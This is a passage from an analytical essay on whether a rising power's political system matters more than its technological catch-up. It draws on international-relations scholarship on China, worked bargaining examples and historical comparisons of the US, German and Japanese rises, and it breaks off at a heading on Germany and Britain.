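# Whether a Rising Power's Political System Matters More Than Its Technological Catch-Up

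## What is being claimed, and the terms it needs

When a state grows strong quickly, other states have to judge whether its new influence will be safe for them. One view is that this depends more on how the state chooses and restrains its rulers than on how fast it catches up in technology or how much it copies along the way. China is the main case today, and the United States, Germany and Japan are earlier ones. The view implies that China's rise would be less worrying if it had the same economy, laboratories and record of copying foreign technology, but also had free elections, independent courts and an uncensored press.

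John Mearsheimer thinks that whether China is democratic or autocratic "will have little effect on its behavior", as quoted in The Strategist's *The ‘regime security dilemma’ in US–China relations* (2019). He is a realist, one of a school of scholars who explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another. Aaron Friedberg, a political scientist at Princeton, disagrees. In The National Interest's *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*, he calls the Chinese leadership's desire for dominance "in large measure a by-product" of the country's political system.

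The China scholar Andrew Nathan's reply to Friedberg, *Andrew Nathan Responds*, fits neither camp. He argues that a democratic government in Beijing would still want to hold Tibet and Xinjiang, assert authority over Taiwan, press its claims in the East and South China Seas and build up its navy, because of the country's geography, any government there would have those aims. Yet he too expects a democratic China to make Asia more peaceful, because Washington would have got the regime change it wanted and Beijing would no longer have to fear it. If Nathan is right, democracy would make China's rise safer without changing what China wants, and part of the danger that people attribute to the Chinese system comes from how other states react to it.

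The thought experiment must also specify how long the country has been a democracy, because a country that has just held its first free election behaves differently toward its neighbours from one that has held them for decades. Friedberg's essay in The National Interest quotes the political scientist Fei-Ling Wang's warning that an elected government in Beijing, driven by popular emotion, could be more belligerent than the present one while the country is still rising fast. The essay also discusses a book on China's democratic future by Bruce Gilley, who expects perhaps ten turbulent years before relations settle. So the fair comparison is with an established democracy, though the transition to one carries its own risks.

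A test of the claim also has to separate the effects on the world from the effects on America, because a democratic China could be bad news for an American strategist without being bad news for the world in the same sense. Mark Katz, in The National Interest's *Could a Democratic China Supplant America's Role in the World?*, suggests that a democratic China might threaten world order less and America's position in it more, since allies who no longer feared Beijing would need Washington less. Salvatore Babones reaches a similar view in The National Interest's *Could 1989 Have Led to Democracy in China?* He argues that a democratic China would act more responsibly and attract more friends, but its politicians would face more pressure to prove their nationalism, and it would still modernise its armed forces.

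### Terms

A *rising power* is a state whose economic, technological and military strength is growing fast relative to the strongest state. The definition has to be relative because a country can double its output and still fall further behind the leader. Friedberg observes in *Aaron Friedberg's Position* that leaders usually define their country's interests more broadly as its capabilities increase.

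*Technological catch-up* means that a rising state closes the gap with the technological leader, whether by its own research, licensed transfer, copying or theft. The term covers all four routes, so it leaves open whether the route matters. The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) describes a familiar Chinese sequence of stealing intellectual property, subsidising domestic producers, shutting out foreign competitors and flooding world markets, and warns that this is now happening in AI. This is an objection to how China catches up, and much of it would still apply if China held free elections.

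*Regime type* is the way a state governs itself, above all whether voters can remove their rulers in free elections and whether courts, parliament and press can check them. The most detailed measurements come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, whose *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) sorts countries into four classes. A closed autocracy holds no multiparty elections for its executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but they are not free or fair enough to count as democratic. An electoral democracy has free and fair elections, and a liberal democracy adds civil liberties, equality before the law, and legislative and judicial limits on the executive.

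On this scheme, China is a closed autocracy, India is an electoral autocracy, and Taiwan, Germany and Japan are liberal democracies. The United States lost that status in 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, and is now classed as an electoral democracy. Nord and colleagues place 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side. They estimate that the world has 87 democracies, but the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Anyone making a claim about "democracies" therefore has to specify how democratic a country must be to count, and whether the protection comes from elections or from the checks on whoever wins them.

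China is a clear case. Its constitution rules out any challenge to the Communist Party's leadership, as *Shooting the Suns* (The Ideas Letter) explains. The party controls courts, banks, universities and the media, according to *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution* (Asialink), and the army answers to the party rather than to the state, as Minxin Pei stressed in The National Interest (2011). In AI, China is a close second to the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) compares dozens of strong Chinese developers with three American frontier companies, while *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the Chinese models could slip as much as nine months behind.

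### Four kinds of harm

*Safety of influence* is how far a state's growing power avoids four harms: great-power war, the coercion of weaker states, the spread of repression, and a permanent concentration of power. People who debate China often switch from one of these harms to another, though a state can be dangerous in one of these ways and not in others.

Great-power war has the largest body of statistical evidence. The best-known finding, called the democratic peace, is that democracies very rarely fight wars against each other. This does not guarantee that a powerful democracy will treat a weak dictatorship well, or even a weak democracy that it could bully without a war.

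Coercion covers threats, economic pressure, the overthrow of governments and the seizure of territory. Democracies have a much less favorable record here. In *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published in Current Affairs, Nathan Robinson points to the American invasion of Vietnam, the governments the United States has overthrown and the wars it began after the September 11 attacks, and contends that China has done nothing comparable. He also argues that authoritarianism is an internal feature of a country, and that outsiders who want to know whether a state threatens them should ask whether it is aggressive rather than autocratic.

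This is partly right. If past conduct were a good enough guide, nobody would need regime type as a stand-in for it. The Biden administration also relied on conduct in its strategy. In wording that Common Dreams quotes, it credited many non-democracies with giving up aggression and interference abroad, which raised an awkward question about autocratic American allies that had not. But a rising power by definition gains options it never had before, so its conduct while weak reveals little about its conduct when strong. Regime type is one of the few things an observer can see in advance, though whether it predicts anything is an empirical question.

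Repression can spread without war or threats. A government can sell surveillance equipment, lend to a dictator facing sanctions, or show by its own success that a country can grow rich without free elections. Robinson's distinction between internal and external features is weakest here, because this harm consists of domestic methods spreading to other countries.

A permanent concentration of power would mean that one state, company or small group gained control over force, wealth and information, with no effective check and no way to reverse it. No such case exists, so any evidence must be indirect. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most likely source of this danger, but he also lists democracies and AI companies as possible sources.

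### Three versions of the claim

"The political system matters more than the technology" can mean at least three things, and they are not equally easy to defend.

On the *exclusive* version, harm depends only on how autocratic a state is, not on its technology. None of the scholars above holds this view, and a single autocracy that became more dangerous to its neighbours as its arsenal improved would refute it. Even Amodei, who worries about autocracies more than most, thinks North Korea is more repressive than China but a lesser AI risk, because it has no significant AI industry.

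In the *comparative* version, the political system and technological catch-up both matter, but the political system matters more. If *A* is how autocratic a state is, *P* is the power it gains from catching up and *H* is the harm it does, the claim is roughly that *H* = *aA* + *bP*, with *a* larger than *b*. It would count against this version if rising powers with very different regimes behaved much alike at the same relative strength, while states with similar regimes behaved very differently depending on how far they had caught up.

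Autocracy and power also have no common unit, so *a* and *b* can be compared only after someone picks a scale, usually by comparing a typical change in one with a typical change in the other. What counts as typical depends on the period. Even if the same causes were at work throughout, catch-up would explain most of the variation in great powers' behaviour in decades when they were industrialising at different speeds under similar monarchies, while regime type would explain most of it in decades when they were equally advanced but politically divided.

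The *conditional* version avoids this difficulty. In it, catch-up gives a state power, and the political system determines how the state uses it. Harm is then *H* = *P* × *g*(*A*), where *g* is the harm that each unit of power does under a given regime. Asking which factor matters more is like asking whether a field's area comes from its length or its width. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *g* is 0.1 for a settled democracy and 0.4 for a closed autocracy. With one unit of power, the difference in harm is 0.3, perhaps too small to notice. With ten units, it is 3. Unlike the other versions, this one predicts that the gap between regimes should widen as states grow stronger, and that advanced AI should widen it further if it gives its holders far more power than before.

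Evidence would count against the conditional version if it showed that democracies and autocracies put the same capability to the same uses, or that the difference in their behavior stays the same or shrinks as their power grows, for instance because nuclear weapons make every strong state cautious. The conditional version is the most plausible of the three. If it is true, people who worry about catch-up are right about a good deal, since a hostile autocracy that never catches up can do only limited harm.

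### What each version would mean for policy

If growing power is dangerous whoever holds it, the sensible policy is to slow every serious challenger. That is roughly Mearsheimer's advice on China in *Foreign Affairs* (reposted by Viet-Studies). He argues that the logical choice for the United States after the Cold War was to "slow China's rise", and that it did the opposite. The same reasoning would apply to a democratic China. If the offence is copying technology, the remedy is to enforce patents and trade secrets against anyone, including allies.

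The comparative version suggests treating states according to how they govern themselves, by sharing technology with democracies, withholding it from autocracies, and perhaps encouraging political change. But every government cares about *regime security*, its hold on power at home as distinct from the country's safety from attack. Defense Priorities argues that American efforts to rally the world's democracies make Beijing and Moscow more afraid for theirs. If Nathan's account is right, those fears are a source of the danger. The conditional version supports a narrower policy of restricting the technologies that would do most harm in the hands of an unchecked government. It also gives citizens of democracies a reason to watch the checks on their own governments.

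### Why the claim is hard to test

Rising powers are few. Samuel Huntington listed six modern great powers that expanded as they industrialised: Britain, France, Germany, Japan, the United States and the Soviet Union. His list appears in VietNamNet's reprint of *Hegemony with Chinese Characteristics*. These countries differed in geography, neighbours, weapons and century as well as in regime, and six cases are too few to separate that many possible causes. Researchers can get thousands of observations by counting each pair of states once per year, but most of those states were never rising powers.

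Regimes also change while states rise. Japan in 1925 had party cabinets and a new law giving all adult men the vote; ten years later the military was gaining control. A study that assigns Japan one regime for its whole ascent will misclassify part of that period. Researchers who code each year separately have to consider whether the rise itself helped cause the change. Researchers also cannot vary a real country's regime while holding its strength constant. They can do this with an imaginary country in a survey, but the responses measure what people fear rather than what states do.

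The thought experiment has its own weakness, which is that a country's regime and its technology are not independent. On an old view, autocrats must choose between tight control and innovation. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) presents China as a state that avoided the choice by adapting its methods of control. International Policy Digest's *A Democratic China and Russia Would be More of a Challenge* argues that the system still holds the country back, because officers often win promotion for loyalty over competence, soldiers lose training time to ideology, and internal security takes as much money as defence. On that account, a China that became democratic would not keep the same economy and army. It would have more power but do less harm with each unit of it. With the invented numbers above, its power would have to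 quadruple before the two effects cancelled out, but nobody knows the real numbers.

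## Theories of what makes a rising power dangerous

Aaron Friedberg's 2011 account is the most detailed explanation of why an autocracy might do more harm than a democracy of equal strength. He starts by agreeing with realists that as states grow stronger, they reach beyond their borders for markets, materials and safe trade routes, and challenge boundaries and institutions that others settled while they were weak. He thinks China's leaders want it to become the strongest country in Asia, able to resolve disputes on its own terms and sometimes to influence who governs its neighbours, though perhaps not to conquer them. Any state in China's position would want some of this, but Friedberg argues that one-party rule makes China want more.

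### An insecure ruling party

Friedberg argues in The National Interest that China's leaders have more to lose than elected politicians do, because they could lose their privileges, their freedom or their lives if Communist Party rule ended. He thinks they also sincerely believe that only the party can keep China from chaos. They therefore put staying in power ahead of every other aim. Because they have not won an election, they have to keep proving that they deserve to rule, and for thirty years economic growth was their best proof.

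The essay in The National Interest argues that growing strength gives the party further ways to protect itself. When foreign governments defer to Beijing, Chinese citizens can see that the party has restored the country's greatness, and the party would need such successes more if growth faltered. A public humiliation abroad would have the opposite effect, so the party has reason to make China so much stronger than its neighbours that none will risk a confrontation. The party also wants to deter them from helping separatists in Tibet and Xinjiang. It fears the example that thriving democracies on China's borders set for Chinese citizens, so it prefers pliant governments there and has a motive to influence how those countries develop.

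Friedberg expects that even a strong democratic China would want a leading role in Asia, and perhaps a veto over developments it disliked. But its government would not need foreign deference to justify itself, and it could live beside other democracies without fearing their example. Politicians who wanted to settle old scores would have to compete with others who wanted to spend money on schools and health care instead. He concludes in The National Interest that the United States could learn to live with such a China as the dominant power in East Asia, much as Britain came to accept American dominance in the Western Hemisphere.

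He also argues that other states have to prepare for the worst even when China's leaders are not planning an attack, because autocracies can hide their plans and weapons better than democracies can and find it easier to attack without warning. In The National Interest, he cites China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and its attack on India in 1962. If Beijing suddenly published a large amount of military data, he thinks American analysts would search it for signs of deception and would be right to do so.

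RealClearWorld's *Ideology, power and the U.S.-China rivalry* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Friedberg concludes that ideology matters "at least as much as power", the comparative version of the claim. Elsewhere in his essay, he says that China's political system will decide how the country defines and pursues its aims, which is closer to the conditional version. His evidence fits the conditional version better, because he describes how a ruling party might use its strength but has no measure of how much of China's conduct comes from the party and how much from the strength.

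### Insecurity can also restrain

Fei-Ling Wang draws on the same insecurity to warn that an elected government could be belligerent. Such a government would be "free from the debilitating concerns for its own survival", which Wang thinks restrain the party. Today's leaders know that a crowd angry at Japan can turn on them, so they often hold it back. Friedberg reports the same restraint in The National Interest and concedes that an elected government might feel much less of it.

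More recent research gives this worry some support. *A World Safe for Autocracy*, from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research centre, summarises a seminar by Jessica Chen Weiss, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, Chinese social media filled with calls to shoot down her plane, but the army did not do so. In surveys, most Chinese respondents support military spending and see the American presence in Asia as a threat. Weiss's own survey experiments suggest that tough but vague threats leave the government some room to back down, though people disapprove if it then does too little.

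These opinions formed under censorship and patriotic schooling. Friedberg expects a free press to challenge the party's version of history, but that would take years. He takes comfort in Wang's confining the danger to the years of rapid rise, though those are the years this report is about.

Nathan traces China's aims to its geography. He sees its leaders as realists, unlike Iran's rulers, who he thinks harm their own security for a cause. In his view, one-party rule adds to the danger by making the United States China's enemy. He quotes Friedberg's description of American strategy, whose ultimate aim is to hasten a peaceful revolution in China, and remarks that any government threatened in this way would behave suspiciously.

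If Washington gave up all hope of changing China's system and the party stayed in power, much of the danger would disappear on Nathan's account, but on Friedberg's much of it would remain, because the party would still need deference abroad and still fear the example set by its neighbours. Nathan's reasoning also implies that the danger comes from the relationship between two states rather than from one of them, so a democratic China facing a hostile, autocratic America might behave much as China does now.

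One episode in Friedberg's National Interest essay fits Nathan's account rather well. American support for Taiwan deepened in the 1990s, even though self-interest alone might have favoured dropping the island to remove a possible cause of war. Friedberg attributes this to Taiwan's change from an anti-Communist dictatorship into a democracy. Beijing had claimed the island all along. Regime type mattered here through its effect on the policy of the established democracy, the United States.

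### What kind of world one-party rule needs

A rising power can also change the rules that other states live under. The liberal international order consists of the institutions, open markets and shared principles that the United States and its allies built after 1945. In *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order*, Weiss and Wallace (2021) argue that many of that order's fundamental principles conflict with Communist Party rule. They argue that the party could accept an older arrangement, in which each government is sovereign at home and markets operate inside domestic systems of control.

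One framework explains China's conduct on particular issues by two features of its domestic politics. *Centrality* is how much an issue matters to the party's hold on power, and *heterogeneity* is how far interests inside China differ over it. In the later version that APARC describes, Taiwan is central and almost nobody in China disputes the official position, so foreign pressure tends to backfire. Exchange rates are central too, but Chinese interest groups disagree about them, and outsiders can sometimes strengthen one group against another. UN peacekeeping is peripheral, and Beijing has been flexible about it.

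Concern for regime security can even lead a government to make concessions. China has compromised in some border disputes to make itself safer at home. Its leaders used to see limits on carbon emissions as a threat to growth, but then decided that environmental disaster was a greater threat to stability. They have also limited their support for Russia's war in Ukraine because they fear sanctions more than they value solidarity with another autocracy. The same regime made all these choices, so knowing that China is an autocracy is not enough to predict whether it will be aggressive on a given issue, though it helps more in predicting where Beijing will refuse to compromise.

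In *China and the Logic of Illiberal Hegemony*, Lim and Ikenberry (2022) ask what order China would build if it could. They assume that every leading state tries to protect its own political system, citing Woodrow Wilson's aim of making the world safe for democracy. Unlike Britain and the United States, China has risen within an order that threatens its political system at home. They expect China to extend abroad the bargain by which the party governs at home, in which citizens accept a state above the law in return for prosperity, security and national pride.

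They describe this order through three principles they call logics. Under the logic of difference, governments choose their own political and economic systems and are less bound by outside rules. Under the logic of win-win, China supplies loans, trade and investment, so that countries gain more by cooperating with it than by opposing it. Under the logic of partnerships, states settle disputes between themselves, without an impartial judge. None of these principles is repressive as stated, and a poor country might well prefer them to being told how to run its institutions.

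Lim and Ikenberry think the repression would come later, as a by-product. Making a whole country richer takes decades and often fails, whereas winning over its leaders is quick. A ruler who depends on a small circle is cheaper to win over than one who must satisfy millions of voters, so deals are easiest to make with governments that few people control, and the deals then help those governments survive. Chinese lending goes disproportionately to countries that are more corrupt and less democratic, often on secret terms. In Sri Lanka, it paid for a port, an airport and a cricket stadium that helped the country's rulers politically but earned poor returns.

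They use the South China Sea as an example of how such an order settles disputes. The Philippines began legal proceedings against China in 2013 and won in 2016. Beijing, which had already built artificial islands in the disputed waters, declared the ruling void and kept tightening its control. Without a judge, the stronger side tends to win. This is coercion short of war, and it becomes easier as China's power grows.

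Lim and Ikenberry call their account of the long-term effects speculation, and it has gaps. Autocracies may borrow more from China partly because other lenders turn them away. Democracies sometimes refuse to accept a judge too. The United States never ratified the convention that the South China Sea tribunal applied, and it has disabled the World Trade Organization's appeals body by blocking appointments. It also supported many friendly dictators during the Cold War. The argument about cheap elites is better than the one about courts, but it explains only how repression might spread, and not why a great power would start a war.

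### The Chinese case for many systems

Chinese officials see a danger in the attempt to make every country liberal. In a 2017 speech that Lim and Ikenberry quote, Xi Jinping asked countries to respect each other's "development paths and social systems". Beijing also objects to alliances, arguing that when members make themselves safer, countries outside the alliance become less safe and respond. In 2014 Xi proposed that Asians look after Asia's security themselves, which would exclude the United States.

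ChinaFile quotes a Chinese newspaper editorial which says that the West has no real interest in spreading democracy and uses it as cover for expanding its own interests. Zhang Ruizhuang of Nankai University, in the title of a chapter in Toje's edited book *Will China's Rise Be Peaceful?* (2018), says that China "is not up for challenging the global order" despite its new assertiveness. But Liu Junning, an advocate of political reform whom Friedberg quotes, expects an authoritarian and nationalistic China to become a threat and a liberal one to be a constructive partner.

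The case for plurality is stronger than its Western critics usually allow. If no state tried to change how another governs itself, governments would have one less reason to fear each other, and Nathan's account implies that this reason is important. APARC reports Weiss's related view that China's strategy makes autocracy more viable, and its example more appealing, but does not depend on defeating democracy elsewhere. She thinks the two systems could coexist if both sides interfered less in other societies.

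Beijing does not always act on its own principle. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* notes that China praises a world with many centres of power but has blocked serious paths to reform of the UN Security Council, where it holds a veto. According to research cited by Lim and Ikenberry, China has supported a friendly ruler in Cambodia with money, arms and diplomacy when opponents challenged him. Perry World House's *The Defensive Aggressor* says that China uses its image as a predictable defender of the status quo to divide the United States from its allies.

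The argument is not wrong just because it benefits Beijing. A larger problem is that the principle protects governments rather than the people they govern. It might make war between great powers less likely while also making it less risky for a dictator to imprison his critics. People who weigh those harms differently will disagree about whether such a world is safer.

### When the danger is the shift in power

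Realists consider a rising power's political system largely secondary. Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) shaped the modern school, started from the fact that no government stands above states to protect them. Each must look after itself, so states with very different political systems behave in similar ways, such as arming and forming alliances against the strongest state. Waltz accepted that domestic politics affects a country's decisions, but he thought the broad pattern of international politics could be explained without it.

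John Mearsheimer argues that a state can never be certain what others intend, and that intentions can change, so a great power is safest if it dominates its own region and keeps any rival from dominating another. By this reasoning, even a democratic China would try to push the United States out of Asia.

In Waltz's realism, a balance between great powers helps keep the peace. A. F. K. Organski, who set out power-transition theory in 1958, thought the danger was greatest when a challenger drew level with the leader, provided the challenger was also dissatisfied with the existing order. Regime type can therefore matter in Organski's theory in a way it does not in Waltz's, because it can contribute to that dissatisfaction. If Weiss and Wallace are right that liberal principles conflict with one-party rule, then China's political system is one of the things that make it dissatisfied.

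Supporters of these theories often cite the historical record. Toje reports that Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist, examined sixteen cases since the fifteenth century in which a rising power challenged an established one, and that three quarters ended in war. China's foreign minister Wang Yi cited a similar study in 2013, with eleven wars in fifteen cases. But all of Allison's wars took place before nuclear weapons existed, and Toje adds that the United States overtook Britain peacefully. A rate of three in four shows that such periods are dangerous but doesn't explain why a quarter of the cases avoided war. Regime type might help explain the difference. Weiss argues in *China and the Future of World Politics* that structural trends and historical patterns do little to explain the particular decisions that lead to conflict or avoid it.

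The argument in International Policy Digest that one-party rule holds China back goes further than realists need to. On this view, democracy would not change China's aims but would make China better at achieving them. Secure property rights would encourage investors, open debate would expose bad plans before they failed, and voters would remove incompetent leaders. If China's income per person equalled Japan's, its economy would be twice the size of America's.

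The article's evidence for unchanged aims is weaker than its argument about strength. It lists democracies with territorial ambitions or quarrels, including India, Israel, West Germany, and South Korea in its dispute with Japan. But South Korea and Japan have not fought over the islands they both claim, and West Germany achieved unification without a war. These cases show that democracies keep their claims, but not whether they pursue them by the same means. The article also counts Nazi Germany as an exception to the rule that free countries generate more power, which is a large exception for anyone worried about great-power war.

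### What China says it wants

Friedberg and the realists agree that a stronger China will want more. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025) disputes this. It examines 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi, and traces three expressions through official language: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States". It concludes that China is a status quo power that cares most about its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations, and that its leaders focus more on domestic than foreign affairs.

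The study's introduction, which Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* reprints with a commentary, also argues that almost every major issue Beijing cares about today goes back at least to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. China's claims have therefore lasted through several changes of regime, as well as growth in its economic output from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. If aims grew with power, new claims should have appeared by now.

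This result counts against the realist expectation that ambitions expand with capabilities, and it supports Nathan's view that China's aims do not depend much on who governs it. Kang and colleagues agree with Friedberg that the party worries above all about its own survival, but they find that this worry leads it to focus on problems at home. Regime insecurity alone therefore does not determine whether a government will seek dominance abroad.

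Critics replied in the same journal. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that the data show only what China says it wants. The original study had already addressed this, noting that Beijing teaches the same statements to its own schoolchildren, so they are at least what it wants its people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones replies that a government may want its people to believe something it does not believe itself. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, defends the study by arguing that leaders would suffer politically if they openly contradicted a message repeated to 1.4 billion people. One of its readers comments that earlier empires seldom announced their ambitions either, and that imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere". Counting words cannot distinguish an expansionist government from a contented one if both would publish much the same words.

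In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that searching for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Another objection in the exchange is that China's willingness to take risks has grown with its capabilities, as clashes with its neighbours show, even if its goals have stayed the same. Both sides could then be right, since one measures goals and the other measures risk-taking. Limited aims offer little reassurance if they include Taiwan, because a war over the island could be the largest of the century.

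### How a peaceful rise can still cause a war

A rising power can be dangerous even if it wants nothing that belongs to others, because of the *commitment problem*, a state's inability to convince others that it will keep its promises once it is strong enough to break them. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell made this a central explanation of war. The example below illustrates their reasoning with invented numbers.

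Two states share a prize, such as the income from a territory, that is worth 1 today and 1 tomorrow. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.7 today but only 0.3 tomorrow, when its rival will have caught up. The winner keeps the prize from then on, and war costs the declining state 0.1, so fighting today is worth 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3 to the declining state.

To keep the peace, the rising state can offer all of today's prize, which is worth 1. Tomorrow it will need to offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to the declining state. It attacks today because it expects to get more than that by fighting, even though its rival has threatened nobody and has offered all it can.

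Both sides would prefer a bargain to war. Suppose the rising state also loses 0.1 by going to war, so fighting today is worth 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. If its courts, parliament and press make a promise of 0.4 tomorrow believable, the declining state gets 1.4 from peace and the rising state keeps 0.6, so each does better than by fighting. Any believable promise above 0.3 would be enough to make the declining state prefer peace.

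| Chance of winning tomorrow | Cost of war to the declining state | Believable promise for tomorrow | Value of war today | Value of peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | None | 1.3 | 1.2 | War |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | None | 1.3 | 1.35 | Peace |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | None | 0.9 | 1.0 | Peace |

The first two rows have the same catch-up but different outcomes, as the conditional version of the claim predicts. But the last two rows show peace without any promise. In one, the rising state catches up more slowly, so the declining state can safely wait. In the other, war would be so destructive that attacking makes no sense, which is roughly how nuclear weapons are supposed to work. Institutions matter most when a state is catching up fast and war doesn't look destructive enough to deter an attack.

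### Whether democracies keep their promises better

The example assumes that free institutions make a promise believable, and there is some reason to think so. A democracy has trouble secretly preparing to break its word because its officials leak and its opposition asks questions. Daniel Kliman argues from historical cases that this openness made rising democracies easier for others to trust. A promise is also more believable if somebody can hold the ruler to it. As Lim and Ikenberry describe China, the party stands above the legal institutions that might do so, and Xi increasingly personifies the party.

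However, elections regularly replace the people who made the promise. The United States signed the nuclear agreement with Iran under one president and left it under the next, and it has left the Paris climate agreement twice. Central control does not guarantee that an autocracy will keep its promises either, though stable leadership might make it look more dependable. APARC reports that Chinese local officials often game environmental rules to raise growth and win promotion, which undermines Beijing's pledges on carbon emissions.

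Studies have reached different conclusions about whether democracies are more reliable allies than autocracies. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that autocracies broke their alliance commitments more often than democracies did, as did major powers and states whose power had changed since they signed. A rising democracy's power is changing by definition, and it will probably become a major power, so it would have two of these risk factors. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid in war. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocracies can make threats about as credibly as democracies, because powerful insiders can punish a leader who backs down. She excluded regimes in which the leader controls those insiders, and China has moved in that direction as Xi has concentrated authority.

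A rising power has to promise not to use its future strength, which is different from an ally's promise to help. There is little direct evidence on whether states keep such promises, but two well-known cases suggest that neither democracies nor autocracies are very reliable. In 1850 the United States agreed with Britain that neither would exclusively control a canal across Central America. By 1901 the United States was stronger and wanted sole control, and Britain signed a new treaty that allowed it. In 1984 China promised Britain that Hong Kong would keep its autonomy and freedoms for fifty years after the 1997 handover, but in 2020 Beijing imposed a national security law that the British government called a clear breach.

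The United States negotiated an end to its promise, and Britain lost a say over an unfinished canal. Hong Kong's residents lost much of their freedom to speak and organise. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a declining state should consider how much it would lose if a promise failed, as well as how likely the promise is to fail. In the example, a declining state would have no reason to attack if it expected its successor to leave it 0.35 tomorrow even without a promise. So being overtaken by a democracy could be safer, even if it kept its word no better than other states, provided that it wanted less from the countries it overtook.

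## Past rising powers compared: the United States, Germany and Japan

Comparing rising powers that all copied stronger economies but were governed differently can separate the effects of a political system from those of technological catch-up. The United States, Germany and Japan each took machines, designs and know-how from stronger economies, and each closed much of the gap within a few generations. If copying and catching up were enough to cause a war, all three should have fought the country they were catching up with. Japan counts as two cases because it rose under an emperor and a powerful army before 1945 and again as a democracy afterwards.

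| Case | Regime | Copying | Security ties to the leader | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, 1890s–1920s | Democracy, with many people excluded from voting | Textile machinery, smuggled or memorised a century earlier | None before 1917 | Britain gave way; no war |
| Germany and Britain, 1890s–1914 | Elected parliament, but the emperor controlled foreign policy | Steelmaking, machinery and British trademarks | None | Naval race, then war |
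| Imperial Japan, Britain and the United States, 1890s–1941 | Mixed; the army dominated in the 1930s | Western ships, weapons and factories | Alliance with Britain, 1902–1923 | Two decades of alliance, later war with both |
| Postwar Japan and the United States, 1950s–1990s | Democracy | Mostly licensed technology, with some theft | Dependence on American protection | Trade conflict; no military rivalry |

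Every rise in the table involved copying, so copying alone cannot explain why only some ended in war. Regime type fits the outcomes better, but the cases also differ in security ties, distance and culture.

### The United States and Britain

Samuel Slater learned the cotton trade as an apprentice to a leading English manufacturer, then sailed for America in 1789. Britain was trying to keep its textile technology at home, so he disguised himself as a farmer, according to Fox Business' *US to China*. He knew the Arkwright spinning frame well enough to reproduce it, and set up the first water-powered textile mill in the United States. About twenty years later Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, talked his way into several British mills, memorised the plans of the Cartwright power loom and built his own version in America.

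American officials encouraged the pirating of foreign technology. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, urged the country in his 1791 *Report on Manufactures* to reward people who brought in "improvements and secrets of extraordinary value". History News Network's *America's History of Industrial Espionage*, which draws on the historian Doron Ben-Atar, reports that state governments paid for smuggled machines. Americans also obtained federal patents on technology they had pirated abroad, although the law reserved patents for original inventors.

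Britain and the United States did go to war in 1812, but over shipping, the seizure of sailors and the western frontier, not looms. American power became a serious problem for Britain only much later. *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024) gives the historian Paul Kennedy's figures for industrialisation, on a scale where Britain in 1900 is 100. In 1880 Britain stood at 87, the United States at 38, Germany at 25 and Japan at 9. By 1913, according to the Paul Bairoch estimates that Kennedy used, the United States had reached 126, Britain 115 and Germany 85. The United States had caught up further than Germany, and it had a larger population. If the extent of catch-up had decided whom Britain fought, Britain would have fought the United States rather than Germany.

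Britain had an earlier chance to stop this rise. During the American Civil War it could have recognised the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that had broken away, and helped split its future competitor in two, and some British politicians wanted to do so for that reason. An essay from the Hoover Institution argues that the prime minister, Lord Palmerston, held back mainly because he did not want to inflame British workers, who had family in the North and were agitating for political reform themselves. Owen (1994), in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, places the decisive change later, after Lincoln's preliminary Emancipation Proclamation of September 1862 turned British opinion against helping the South. Palmerston also had military and legal reasons for caution. But on both accounts, the political character of the United States mattered because British ministers had to answer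 to a public that cared about it.

The next serious crisis came in 1895, when President Grover Cleveland and his secretary of state, Richard Olney, demanded that Britain accept arbitration of a border dispute between Venezuela and British Guiana. They accused Britain of violating the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European expansion in the Americas. Lord Salisbury, by then prime minister, replied that the dispute was none of their business. In December Congress voted unanimously to fund a commission that would settle the border itself, and the United States would enforce the result by whatever means necessary.

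The British cabinet voted on 11 January 1896 to accept the commission. Owen reports that Salisbury opposed this, would have accepted war and nearly resigned, but that Colonial Secretary Joseph Chamberlain and other admirers of the United States outvoted him. An international panel gave Britain most of the land in 1899. But Teaching American History's *The Olney Corollary* notes that by going to arbitration, Britain appeared to concede that Washington could referee disputes anywhere in the Americas. Britain then gave way over the Central American canal and the Alaskan border too. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* describes all three disputes as complete American victories that followed naturally from power and strategic advantage, and finds that they caused little resentment in Britain.

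### Germany and Britain

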